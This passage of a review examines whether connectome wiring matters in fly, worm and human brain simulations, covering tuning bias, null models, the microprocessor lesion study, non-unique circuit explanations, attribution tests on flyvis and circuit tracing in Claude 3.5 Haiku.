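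The real wiring does outperform shuffled wiring in some experiments. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) trained a network with the male fly's wiring, about 25.6 million connections, to add numbers, and it did better than versions with swapped connections. They trained the strength of every connection separately for each wiring, with the same amount of training, so the real wiring had no training advantage. But they made five swaps per connection, which left less than 0.6% of the original connections in place, so the comparison cannot show which feature of the wiring helped. The trained strengths also need not resemble those in a fly.

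### Physiology tuned for one wiring

Even a well-chosen null can be at an unfair disadvantage. Modellers have to choose the physiology that a connectome lacks, and they often adjust it until the model with the real wiring works. If they then use the same physiology with the null wiring, the real wiring may perform better simply because they tuned the physiology to it.

Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, measures how much this matters by comparing real and null wirings in three ways:

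- *Shared tuning.* Take every setting of the physiology at which the real-wiring model works, run the null wiring at the same settings, and average the difference in score. This is common practice.
- *Separate tuning.* Find the five settings at which each wiring scores best, and compare the two averages.
- *Data-limited tuning.* Do the same, but use only settings that agree with independent measurements of the animal.

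Shared tuning, in which settings chosen to suit the real wiring are also used for the null wiring, favours the real wiring even when the two are equally good. Suppose each works at half of all settings, independently of the other, and scores 1 when it works and 0 when it fails. A modeller who keeps only the settings at which the real wiring works will find that the real wiring scores 1 and the null wiring averages 0.5.

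In practice, a good setting tends to help both wirings. If the scores follow a bell curve and the modeller selects settings by the same score, Liu shows that the false advantage is

bias = σ (1 − ρ) λ

σ is how widely the scores vary between settings, ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, and λ depends on how strict the selection is. λ is about 0.8 if half of the settings pass and 1.75 if only a tenth do. With σ at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, the false advantage is 0.04 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. A shared-tuning comparison is therefore more misleading when fewer settings make the model work.

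Liu checked this with placebo comparisons between two connectomes shuffled in the same way, arbitrarily labelling one of them "real". Shared tuning gave the labelled connectome an average advantage for all six kinds of shuffle, although for one kind the advantage was small enough to be due to chance. The average advantage ranged from about 0.015 in a model of the mushroom body to 0.18 in a model of the fly's compass.

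Separate tuning removes this bias but can still give the wrong answer about the animal, because a wiring may do best with physiology that no fly has. In one test with invented scores, Liu made the real wiring better only at unrealistic settings and worse by 0.045 at realistic ones. Shared tuning put the real wiring ahead by 0.028, and separate tuning put it ahead by 0.023. Data-limited tuning correctly put it behind, but by only 0.004, so this method is more useful for judging which wiring is better than for measuring the difference.

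### The mushroom body

The result in Liu's model of the mushroom body depended on which of these comparisons was used. In the model, as in real flies, a reward or punishment releases dopamine, which weakens the connections from the active Kenyon cells to some of the output neurons that promote approach or avoidance. The model learned 60 odours in sequence and was then scored on how accurately it remembered them.

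The three main types of Kenyon cell are γ, αβ and α′β′. To test whether their different outputs matter, Liu shuffled the outputs among all the Kenyon cells, regardless of type, and ran the real and shuffled wirings at 200 settings of seven unmeasured quantities. The real wiring scored 0.091 higher than the shuffled wiring under shared tuning and 0.093 higher under separate tuning, but 0.092 lower under data-limited tuning.

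The result depended on one of the seven quantities, the share of α′β′ cells among the Kenyon cells that respond to an odour. In this model, the outputs of α′β′ cells are less useful for the task than those of the other types, so the real-wiring model performs worse as their share rises. The shuffled model is unaffected, because its outputs no longer depend on cell type. The two models perform about equally when α′β′ cells make up the same share of the active cells as of all Kenyon cells, which is 17.7% (917 of 5,177).

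Earlier experiments found that α′β′ cells are the most excitable type, so their share of the active cells should be above 17.7%. But the real-wiring model learned well enough at only 26 of the 105 settings in that range. Tuning the physiology until the model learned would therefore usually produce a share below 17.7%, where the real wiring looks best. Tuning the models separately didn't help, because the real-wiring model could still end up with an unrealistically low share.

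Measurements of living flies give a more precise figure. An imaging study published in 2026 found that an average odour activates about 10% of αβ cells, 30% of α′β′ cells and 7% of γ cells. Multiplying by the number of cells of each type gives:

| Type | Cells | Active | Active cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| αβ | 1,771 | 10% | 177 |
| α′β′ | 917 | 30% | 275 |
| γ | 2,489 | 7% | 174 |

α′β′ cells make up 275 of 626 active cells, or 44%. Liu ran 120 new settings in which this share was between 34% and 50%. The model with real wiring learned adequately at only one of them, and its memory was 51% accurate on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Models with two kinds of shuffled wiring learned adequately at 34% and 28% of the settings.

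Real flies learn with this wiring, so if the model learns better with scrambled wiring, the fault must lie in the model or in how it uses the measurements. The model may lack a mechanism, such as inhibition that acts differently on each type of Kenyon cell, or it may treat the α′β′ outputs incorrectly. The conditions in the imaging study may also have differed from those of the simulated task. Tuning the model until it works, as is usual, would have hidden the problem.

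Even the simplest assumption, that every cell has the same physiology, can bias the comparison in favour of the real wiring without any tuning. When Liu removed the differences in excitability between cell types, α′β′ cells made up only 2 to 8% of the active cells, and the real wiring did better in every comparison. Whole-brain simulations in which all neurons are alike may contain similar biases that nobody has looked for.

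The reversal appeared again in 200 new settings, for which Liu had written down predictions beforehand. But it is less certain than the advantage at low shares, because only 11 of the new settings had a share above 17.7% and let the real-wiring model learn.

Experimenters can also use the method to decide what to measure. Liu paired claims with unmeasured quantities and asked, for each of the 52 pairs, whether learning the quantity's approximate value could reverse the claim. It could in only two pairs, and the quantity in both was the α′β′ share. Imaging has now measured that share, so the next step is to build a model that can learn when the share is 44%.

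### Claims that survive

Other claims about the fly's wiring were much better supported. In the same mushroom-body model, separate dopamine neurons for reward and punishment improved learning in all three comparisons, but shuffling the outputs of Kenyon cells within each type had little effect. On this task, the model depends on the right organisation by type but not on each cell's exact partners.

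| Feature tested | Shared tuning | Separate tuning | Data-limited tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyon-cell outputs differ by type | +0.091 | +0.093 | −0.092 |
| Exact outputs of each Kenyon cell within a type | +0.019 | +0.002 | +0.038 |
| Separate dopamine for reward and punishment | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Compass: whole circuit | +0.72 | about +0.6 | no data |
| Compass: connections that move the bump | +0.37 | +0.18 | no data |
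| Compass: outputs of the Δ7 neurons | +0.42 | +0.13 | no data |

The last three rows concern the head-direction circuit, the fly's compass. Its neurons form a ring, and a "bump" of activity on the ring marks which way the fly is facing. Other neurons move the bump around the ring when the fly turns, and inhibitory neurons called Δ7 keep it from spreading. A working compass has to hold the bump in place in the dark.

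Liu simulated 155 neurons of this circuit at 400 settings of six unmeasured quantities. The real wiring held a bump at 42% of the settings. That share fell to 10% after shuffling the connections to and from the neurons that push the bump, 5% after shuffling the Δ7 outputs, and 0% after rewiring the whole circuit. Even with each wiring at its own best settings, the real circuit's memory score was 0.88 and the fully rewired circuits scored below 0.29.

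The real circuit also moved its bump in the direction the anatomy predicts in 86% of the runs where the bump followed a simulated turn. With either partial shuffle, the direction was close to chance.

The result depends on the whole circuit having only a few adjustable quantities. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, trained separate gains for each neuron or each cell type. A network with 70% of its connections moved could then hold a heading for 40 time steps as well as the real wiring did but, unlike a fly, it did not arrange the headings on a ring.

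This result is another case of degeneracy, because the real wiring isn't necessary for storing a direction, though it does make one particular mechanism work across a wide range of physiology. A stable heading in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism is correct, and a bump of activity that moves around a ring in the right direction is better evidence. The trained networks were also fragile. Changing all the weights by 1% in the most harmful way raised the median error from 3 degrees to 21.

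### The mirrored connectome

The best score a null wiring can reach is normally unknown, so nobody can be sure whether a comparison with it is fair. Liu found an exception in flyvis, whose neurons sit on a regular grid. Reversing the direction of every connection on the grid, so that a connection reaching two columns to the left now reaches two to the right, is the same as rotating the whole circuit by 180 degrees.

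The rotated circuit responds to an upside-down video exactly as the original responds to an upright one, so its readout only has to reverse the directions. Liu could therefore calculate, without training a network, that the mirrored wiring can detect motion almost as accurately as the real wiring. The table below gives median errors for five trained networks, where lower is better. A network that always outputs zero motion has an error of 5.77.

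| Wiring | Shared tuning | After 2,000 training steps | After 20,000 steps | Known to be achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 5.25 | 5.26 | 5.33 | 5.25 |
| Mirrored | 7.01 | 5.71 | 5.60 | 5.36 |
| Shuffled | 5.74 | 5.50 | 5.47 | unknown |

Under shared tuning, the mirrored circuit scored worse than a network that detects nothing. The readout had learned which direction each neuron's activity indicated in the original circuit, and in the mirrored circuit the same activity indicated the opposite direction. The shuffled circuit's garbled signal lowered the score less than a clear signal interpreted backwards. With this tuning, the mirrored circuit scored below the shuffled one in all 50 published versions of flyvis.

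More training narrowed the gap but did not correct the ranking. Liu continued to 100,000 steps with one network, and by then the ranking depended on when in training the scores were compared, partly because the real-wiring network had got worse. The obvious remedy is to train every wiring fully from scratch, but Liu did not do this for the null wirings. A full run with the real wiring reached an error of 5.59, which was worse than most of the published networks.

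Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, found the same kind of bias in flyvis a few months earlier. When both networks started from values already trained on the connectome, the real wiring had an error of 0.514 after five training steps on a simple motion task, against 0.698 for a random network. When both started from the same untrained values, the random network was ahead by only 0.002. The real wiring still had slightly lower activity, but this advantage disappeared when Dhiman compared it with a random network that kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs.

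This shows that the early advantage came from the inherited values, but not that the fly's wiring is useless for detecting motion. Dhiman stopped training after five or ten steps, whereas the full training of flyvis took about 250,000. The stricter null model also left at least two-thirds of the fly's wiring in place, because it made 250,000 swaps in a network of 1.5 million connections, and each swap moves two connections.

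Of the earlier experiments, the one on worms is better evidence than the one on flies that the wiring itself matters. Creamer and colleagues fitted the connection strengths separately for the worm's real and shuffled wiring, and the real wiring still predicted neural responses much better. Minnick and colleagues gave their rewired fly the same parameters as the original, so it might have failed to find food partly because those parameters suited only the original wiring.

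### What exact wiring adds

Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, separated the properties of the fruit fly larva's connectome that survive shuffling from those that do not. The simulation contains 2,825 neurons and has no fitted physiology. Therianos compared it with 1,000 rewired versions that kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs and its total outgoing strength.

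The connectome and its rewired versions had much the same overall response. One measure compares the largest amplification in a single step with the long-run amplification. It was 1.325 for the connectome, 1.309 on average for the rewired versions and 2.079 for a fully random network. The connectome and rewired versions could also sustain a similar number of independent activity patterns, except when the input was very simple. Part of the agreement in amplification is automatic, because the rewiring preserved the outgoing connection strengths.

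When Therianos stimulated only a few input neurons, activity in the real wiring stayed within a fifth of the network and followed the smell pathway. It spread to two-thirds of the network in the rewired versions and to all of it in a random network. Activity was not confined even in versions that preserved the number of connections between each pair of cell classes, so the confinement depended on the exact connections.

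The mushroom body also stood out, accounting for 44% of the influence on the network's four dominant patterns of activity, compared with an average of 21% and a maximum of 32% in the rewired versions. Therianos had suspected a special role for the lateral horn, another smell centre, but withdrew the claim because random groups of the same number of neurons often scored as highly.

These are properties of a simplified simulation, not measurements of larvae. But they fit the results in adult flies, where most successful predictions were about which neurons a signal reaches. Predicting this requires the map itself, whereas a few summary statistics may be enough to estimate how strongly a brain responds overall.

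The real wiring often has no advantage on tasks unrelated to the animal's life. In *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026) used the worm's connectome as a reservoir. They tested how well a trained readout could recover past inputs from its activity, and measured how many distinct patterns the network could produce. They repeated the tests at 96 combinations of settings, such as input strength.

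Shuffling the worm's connections, their strengths or both raised the average score but made scores depend more on the settings. The shuffled networks also retained old inputs for longer, which helps in a memory test but hurts when only recent events matter. The worm's own wiring gave modest but steady results. A worm has to function at different temperatures, ages and levels of hunger, so steadiness may matter more to it than a high score, although a reservoir is too unlike a living worm to test that idea.

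The comparison also changed the strength of the connections, not just the wiring. Before each test, Churchland and colleagues rescaled every network to have the same spectral radius, a measure of how strongly feedback loops sustain activity. If a shuffle weakens the loops and halves the radius, rescaling doubles the strength of every connection. Stronger connections alone might account for the shuffled networks' higher scores. When the researchers gave all connections the same strength but kept the pattern of excitation and inhibition, shuffling lowered the scores instead. It was also uncertain which connections were excitatory and which were inhibitory, and the researchers had to assign these signs at random for 1,864 of the 3,604 connections.

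Human connectomes, which map bundles of fibres between brain regions rather than single synapses, give similarly mixed results. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which a human connectome retained inputs better than 1,000 rewired versions when the network was on the boundary between stable and chaotic activity. Away from that boundary, the rewired versions did better, unless the researchers penalised them for their longer connections.

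Bertamini and colleagues then separated the effect of which regions connect from that of which connections are strong. The placement of strong connections accounted for between 28% and 75% of the adult connectome's advantage, depending on the null model. Newborns' connectomes did have an advantage due to the wiring itself, but an artificial "small-world" network, with mostly local connections and a few long shortcuts, did just as well.

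## Testing methods of analysis on systems that are fully known

When a simulation of a fly makes a wrong prediction, the error may come from the map, the assumed physiology or the way researchers interpreted the results. Researchers can rule out the first two by testing their methods of analysis on a system they know completely, such as a computer chip or an artificial network, where any failure must come from the method. Such tests are useful because there are few other ways to check an explanation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of mechanistic interpretability, notes that the field has no accepted measure of whether an explanation is faithful or complete.

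### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had already dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon and traced its wiring, much as connectomics researchers trace neurons. The resulting map contains 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches).

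Engineers also know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, so this map is enough to simulate the chip perfectly. Jonas and Kording ran three video games on the simulation (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and treated each game as a separate behaviour. They simulated ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing.

Anyone could therefore predict what the chip would do by running the simulation. The question was whether the methods would also explain how the chip works. A good explanation is the kind engineering students learn. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers to a circuit that adds them. The adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors.

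| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | several "types" | the chip has one physical type of transistor, used in different local circuits |
| Disabling transistors one at a time | 186 that only one game seemed to need | no transistor is specific to a game |
| Comparing a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | a few transistors that respond strongly to certain brightnesses | the five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
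| Correlating pairs of transistors | very weak correlations | the transistors work in close coordination |
| Averaging activity over areas of the chip | rhythms like those in brain recordings | the rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one area's past activity helps to predict another's | some real influences between areas | it also missed a real influence and found a false one |
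| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | patterns that follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip computes |

Some of these findings are correct. The wiring analysis identified the transistors that hold a value from one clock tick to the next, though it covered only the part of the chip around three of its registers (small stores for numbers). But none of the methods revealed the adder or the cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions.

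### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

To imitate the brain lesions that neuroscientists study, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference. Another 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one.

Transistors perform simple operations that any program can use, so Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that a transistor is specialised for a game because only that game fails without it. A biologist might make the same mistake about a neuron that only one behaviour needs. Suppose a fault stops the chip's adder from carrying a 1 from one column to the next. If only one of the three games needs that carry before showing its first picture, that game will fail and the other two will start normally. But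 those two might need the same carry a few seconds later, as might a fourth game that nobody tested. Whether a transistor seems specific to one game therefore depends on which games the researchers ran and how long they watched.

A transistor that is stuck on can also disrupt parts of the chip that it normally doesn't affect. The game then fails because of the fault, even though it doesn't need that transistor to run.

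The experiment does support correct predictions, since forcing one of the 186 transistors on again will make the same game fail again. However, predicting the effect of an intervention does not explain what the transistor does. Jonas and Kording thought lesions would be more informative if they could make the chip repeat a single operation, such as one addition. A theory would also help, because someone who knows that a processor must contain an adder can search for one.

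### Is a chip a fair test?

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between the 6502 processor and a brain "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, they respond differently to the same situation at different times, and learning changes their wiring. Evolution also specialised them for particular tasks, while a small team of engineers designed the 6502 to run any program.

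Jonas and Kording accept that brains and chips differ but argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. The chip is small, has no randomness and contains only one kind of transistor. This answers the points about variability and complexity well, but it answers Sejnowski's point about software less well. Donkey Kong and Space Invaders differ in the program held in memory, which a map of the processor leaves out. A fly has no separate program, so some of its neurons may well be dedicated to one behaviour. The giant fibre neurons that trigger its escape are a likely example.

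In *Can neuroscientists ask the wrong questions?*, the philosopher Lotem Elber-Dorozko argues that a model trained to do a task is likely to explain how the brain does it only if the brain has a subsystem dedicated to that task. Such subsystems usually exist because evolution or development shaped them for the purpose. The fly's compass is a good candidate. The human brain is unlikely to have a subsystem dedicated to chess, so a program trained only to play chess probably works differently from a chess player's brain, even if their activity is correlated.

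On this view, it was unreasonable to expect the chip to contain parts dedicated to each game. But the methods did not reveal this, and produced 186 plausible candidates for such parts. A biologist studying an unfamiliar brain would not know that such candidates were false.

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) argues that trained artificial networks are better test subjects than chips. They are more like brains, because their units add up weighted inputs, work in parallel and learn their connection strengths, and researchers can still observe and change every part. Lindsay also sees a risk in using systems that people already understand, since researchers who know the answer can steer towards it without noticing. She would rather apply a method to a network that nobody has explained, and then test the resulting hypothesis with new experiments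 on the same network.

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) repeated the lesion experiment on a small network they had evolved to play Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves. When they removed one connection at a time, removing the connection from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage. But removing the whole of neuron 0, including that connection, had little effect. A likely reason is that neuron 0 sends the wrong signals when it loses its feedback, which does more harm than sending none.

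Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed parts in many combinations and calculated each part's average contribution, known as its Shapley value. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to earn 100 points. Removing only one doesn't change the score, so neither seems to matter, but their Shapley values are 50 each. In the game-playing network, Fakhar and Hilgetag used this method to identify neuron 0 as the most influential neuron and traced most of its influence to its self-connection. Removing parts in combination can therefore correct some of the errors of single lesions. But the number of combinations doubles with each extra part, so larger systems require sampling. A ranking of parts also doesn't show what each part computes.

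### Many explanations that pass the same tests

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) extends the argument from the chip to AI and describes interpretability methods, including activation patching, as correlation maps. That is inaccurate for activation patching, which is an intervention. Researchers copy activations from one run of a network into another and see how the output changes. But the lesions on the chip were interventions too, so intervening does not guarantee a correct explanation.

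Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation of a network's behaviour would pass the tests that interpretability researchers use. They call such an explanation identifiable, a term from statistics. They trained networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One had two inputs, two layers of three units and one output, and learned XOR, a logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1.

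They searched for explanations in two ways:

- *Circuit first.* They tried every possible circuit, removing the rest of the network each time, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. There were about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.
- *Algorithm first.* They wrote down two ways to compute XOR with logic gates and looked for units that might carry out the intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied those units' activations from one run into another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm implied. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

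A single unit can be interpreted as several different logic gates, depending on the cutoff a researcher chooses for counting it as "on". For example, a unit might have an activation of 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. It is an OR gate with a cutoff of 0.25 and an AND gate with a cutoff of 0.75.

Some of the differences between explanations are minor. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. The first two differ only in which gate the output unit represents, and those gates disagree only when both units feeding it are off, which never happens with the four possible inputs. An experimenter could force both units off and see which gate fits better. But the algorithm-first search already included interventions, and 159 matches still passed.

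When Méloux and colleagues widened the network's layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit-first search rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one explanation. Networks that computed several functions at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four functions.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly. They acknowledge that language models are very different from these networks, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

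The ambiguity here is in how people describe a single network whose weights are known. This differs from degeneracy in the lobster's stomach, where many different circuits can produce the same rhythm.

One reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss themselves, is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. An explanation that correctly predicts what a network will do and shows how to control it is still useful if a second explanation does the same. Physicists, for instance, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

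The reply is convincing as long as people use an explanation only for the inputs and interventions on which they tested it, but less convincing if they want to disable a behaviour. If a network contains two separate circuits that can each produce the behaviour alone, someone who removes one might expect the behaviour to stop, but the other could keep it going. Explanations that describe a network equally well can therefore differ in how useful they are for changing it. Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem, and in these experiments that criterion did not narrow the explanations to one.

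### Ablation and attribution in a model of the fly

In October 2026, Aashish Dhawan of the University of Florida tested interpretability methods on flyvis, the connectome-based simulation of the fly's motion vision. The tests, reported in *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026), used all 50 published versions of flyvis, which differ only in their trained values.

The tests compare two ways of measuring how much a connection matters. **Ablation** removes or replaces a connection's signal and measures how the output changes. In flyvis, a "connection" here means all the synapses from one cell type to another, and there are 604 of them. If M is the model's response to a moving pattern and M′ is the response after ablation, the effect is

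effect = (M − M′) / M

If the response falls from 10 to 7, for example, the connection's effect is 0.3.

**Attribution** estimates these effects without carrying out each ablation. The computer calculates how steeply the response changes when a connection's strength w changes slightly, and multiplies that slope by w:

estimated loss of response ≈ w × ∂M/∂w

If a connection's strength w is 2 and the response rises by 0.3 for each unit of strength, the estimated loss from ablating the connection is 0.6. One calculation gives the slopes for all the connections, which saves a lot of time in large networks. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same down to zero strength, which is often false. Because the network had only 604 connections, Dhawan could ablate every one and compare the estimates with the true effects.

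The true effect of ablating a connection depends on what replaces its signal. Suppose a connection delivers a steady current of 5, plus a small fluctuation that follows the movement in the video. Setting the connection to zero removes both. Replacing its current with an average from other videos keeps the steady part and removes only the fluctuation. The first ablation may have a large effect and the second a small one, and both results are correct because they measure the effects of removing different things.

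Dhawan therefore adjusted the attribution formula to allow for the replacement current. The table shows the results for this method, called edge attribution patching, and for a slower one, integrated gradients, which adds up slopes at 20 points along the way instead of using one. An agreement of 1 means the estimated and true effects put the connections in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Each figure is an average over ten versions of flyvis and two kinds of response.

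| Method | Attribution designed for | Ablation used | Rank agreement | True top 20 in its own top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | zero | zero | 0.89 | 10 |
| Edge attribution patching | zero | average | 0.126 | 10 |
| Edge attribution patching | average | average | 0.872 | 13 |
| Integrated gradients | zero | zero | 0.70 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients | zero | average | 0.06 | 9 |
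| Integrated gradients | average | average | 0.48 | 10 |

Matching the attribution to the ablation raised the rank agreement for edge attribution patching from 0.126 to 0.872. The mismatch mattered much less for finding the most important connections. The mismatched version ranked a connection from the true top 20 above one from outside it about 93% of the time, compared with 97% for the matched version. A mismatch is therefore too damaging for predicting the size of an intervention's effect but tolerable for making a shortlist, although even the best shortlist missed about seven of the 20 most important connections.

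### From important parts to a circuit

Knowing each connection's effect does not reveal which group of connections is enough to produce a behaviour. Dhawan kept the connections with the largest true effects, set all the others to zero and checked whether the model still detected the direction of motion in at least six of eight videos. Dhawan typically had to keep 320 of the 604 connections for the model to pass this test.

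Much smaller circuits seemed to work when Dhawan replaced the other connections' signals with their averages from the same video. In 16 of 20 cases, a search found a circuit that passed, typically with only four or five connections. But 13 of these 16 circuits contained no route from the light-sensing cells to the output, so nothing the eye detected could reach the output through them. They passed because the averages differed from video to video and so carried information about the direction of motion. A high score is therefore weak evidence for a circuit unless researchers have checked what information the replacement signals contain.

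Dhawan also searched for circuits made of whole cell types, starting with 21 types that included the light-sensing cells and the motion detectors T4 and T5. Dhawan then restored up to 15 others one at a time, each time choosing the type that helped most. The search succeeded if at least six of the eight subtypes of T4 and T5 responded to direction much as they did in the complete model.

The search succeeded in 25 of the 50 versions. A cell type called Mi1 was part of every successful circuit, but many other members varied. The motion pathway known from anatomy was enough by itself in only four versions. Dhawan had predicted it would be enough in at least seven of the first ten, but it was enough in one.

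A failed search does not prove that no small circuit exists, because adding one type at a time can miss types that help only in combination. The test for success was also lenient. Of the ten versions that Dhawan studied most closely, six passed it, but only two still passed when the strength of their responses also had to be within a factor of two of the original.

The versions in which the search succeeded were not noticeably better at detecting motion, so we can't use performance to tell which versions have a simple circuit. The versions also don't reliably match the fly. Their T4 and T5 cells preferred roughly the same direction as the real cells in 190 of 400 cases, about twice as often as expected by chance. An explanation that is correct for one version may therefore be wrong for the others and for the fly.

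### Does fly wiring make a network more predictable?

A network is easier to rely on if small changes to its input do not greatly change its output. Dhawan tested this with adversarial inputs, which are ordinary inputs that a computer has changed slightly to cause an error, in this case reporting motion in the wrong direction. For comparison, Dhawan trained convolutional networks, a common type of image-processing network, on the same task. The table gives the smallest change that caused this error, as a fraction of the pattern's contrast, so higher numbers mean more resistance.

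| Network | Adjustable numbers | At contrast 0.5 | At contrast 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| flyvis with its readout | 8,161 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Small convolutional network | 8,161 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Medium | 50,002 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Large | 988,418 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The fly model, flyvis, withstood changes about twice as large as the equally small network did, but its advantage over the larger networks was much smaller. At two lower contrasts, the large network was slightly more resistant than flyvis, although that result came from only two trained copies. At full contrast, no permitted change fooled any of the ten versions of flyvis, while three of the six convolutional networks tested were fooled.

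The fly model's lead may come from something other than its wiring. Flyvis also has feedback connections and time constants, and it trained for 250,000 steps, compared with 30,000 for the convolutional networks. Dhawan did not include a version of flyvis with shuffled wiring, which would have been a more direct test. Resistance to the changes that one search method found also does not guarantee resistance to others.

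The wiring also did not ensure correct predictions about new stimuli. Real flies turn one way when they see a certain stationary pattern of light and dark gradients, and the other way when the pattern is reversed. Dhawan had predicted that at least 35 of the 50 versions would respond the same way, but none responded correctly to both patterns, and neither did any of the convolutional networks.

These results give little support to the claim that biological wiring makes a network easier to predict. The clearest benefit of the wiring is practical. The parts of flyvis correspond to named cells, unlike the units of a convolutional network, so if an analysis picks out Mi1, a biologist can silence Mi1 in a living fly and see whether the result agrees.

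Dhawan used attribution and the circuit search only on flyvis, so fly wiring might still make a network easier to explain. Researchers could test this by training versions of flyvis with shuffled wiring from scratch, applying the same methods to them and comparing how well the estimated effects match the true ones in each network.

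## Explaining and predicting language models from the inside

Developers of a language model know its exact weights, can read its activations and can repeat any intervention. Researchers studying flies and worms lack this access. Jonas and Kording had it for their microprocessor, but their methods did not reveal the chip's adder. A language model is harder to explain than a chip because training produced it, and no engineer can say which parts it should contain.

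### Why single units are hard to read

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In each layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of units called an MLP processes the information at each token separately. A unit typically responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers can't label each unit with a single concept and read the weights between units like a wiring diagram. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) attributes these mixed responses partly to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units.

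Two units are enough to show how superposition works. Suppose concept A sets them to (1, 0), concept B to (−0.5, 0.87) and concept C to (−0.5, −0.87). To detect A, a later part of the network multiplies the two activations by A's pair of numbers and adds the results. This gives 1 when only A is present and −0.5 when only B or only C is, so a cutoff at zero removes the false signals. The network can tell three concepts apart with two units, but a researcher who looks at the first unit alone finds that it reacts to all three. The arrangement works well only if the concepts rarely occur together, because when A and B are both present, each registers at half strength.

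A whole brain emulation would copy a tangled network like this unit by unit. Interpretability researchers instead replace all or part of the network with something simpler that a person can understand, and accept some loss of accuracy. They then have to check that the simplified version works the same way as the original.

### Features, a substitute model and a graph

Ameisen and colleagues, a team at the AI company Anthropic, start by training a second network to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs. The units of this second network are called features. There are far more of them than there are units in a typical layer, up to 30 million in the largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

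error in reproducing the MLPs' output + λ × penalty for active features

The number λ sets how much accuracy the researchers give up to keep most features inactive. In the largest version for Haiku, about 235 features are active at each token on average, and the normalised error is 21.7%. Because so few are active at once, many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it most.

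Next, the researchers replaced the MLPs with the features to build a substitute model. Small errors build up from layer to layer, so the substitute's output often differs from the original's. On a small 18-layer model, the best substitute chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test excluded the easiest tokens by including only those that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure does not apply to Haiku, where the features reproduced the MLPs' output less accurately.

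To study one prompt, the researchers correct the substitute by adding back whatever the features missed at each layer and reusing the attention patterns the original model produced for that prompt. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two reach the output in the same way.

Finally, the researchers draw an attribution graph, in which an arrow from one feature to another shows how much the first contributes to the second. The contribution is the first feature's activation times the weight between them. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and the weight is 0.2, it contributes 0.6. To find a feature's total influence through every route, they calculate A + A² + A³ and so on, where A is the table of rescaled contributions. This is nearly the same sum that gives the total effect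 of one worm neuron on another, except that it ignores whether a contribution is positive or negative. Even for a short prompt, a graph can have millions of arrows. Software removes the least influential parts, typically leaving a tenth of the features and reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%, and the researchers group related features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first or memorised a link between the two cities.

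In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that favours naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that favour the word "Austin". The researchers tested this account by changing activations in Haiku itself, not in the substitute:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and Haiku names the capitals of other states |
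| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" weakens, but "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Haiku gives an answer that is not a capital |
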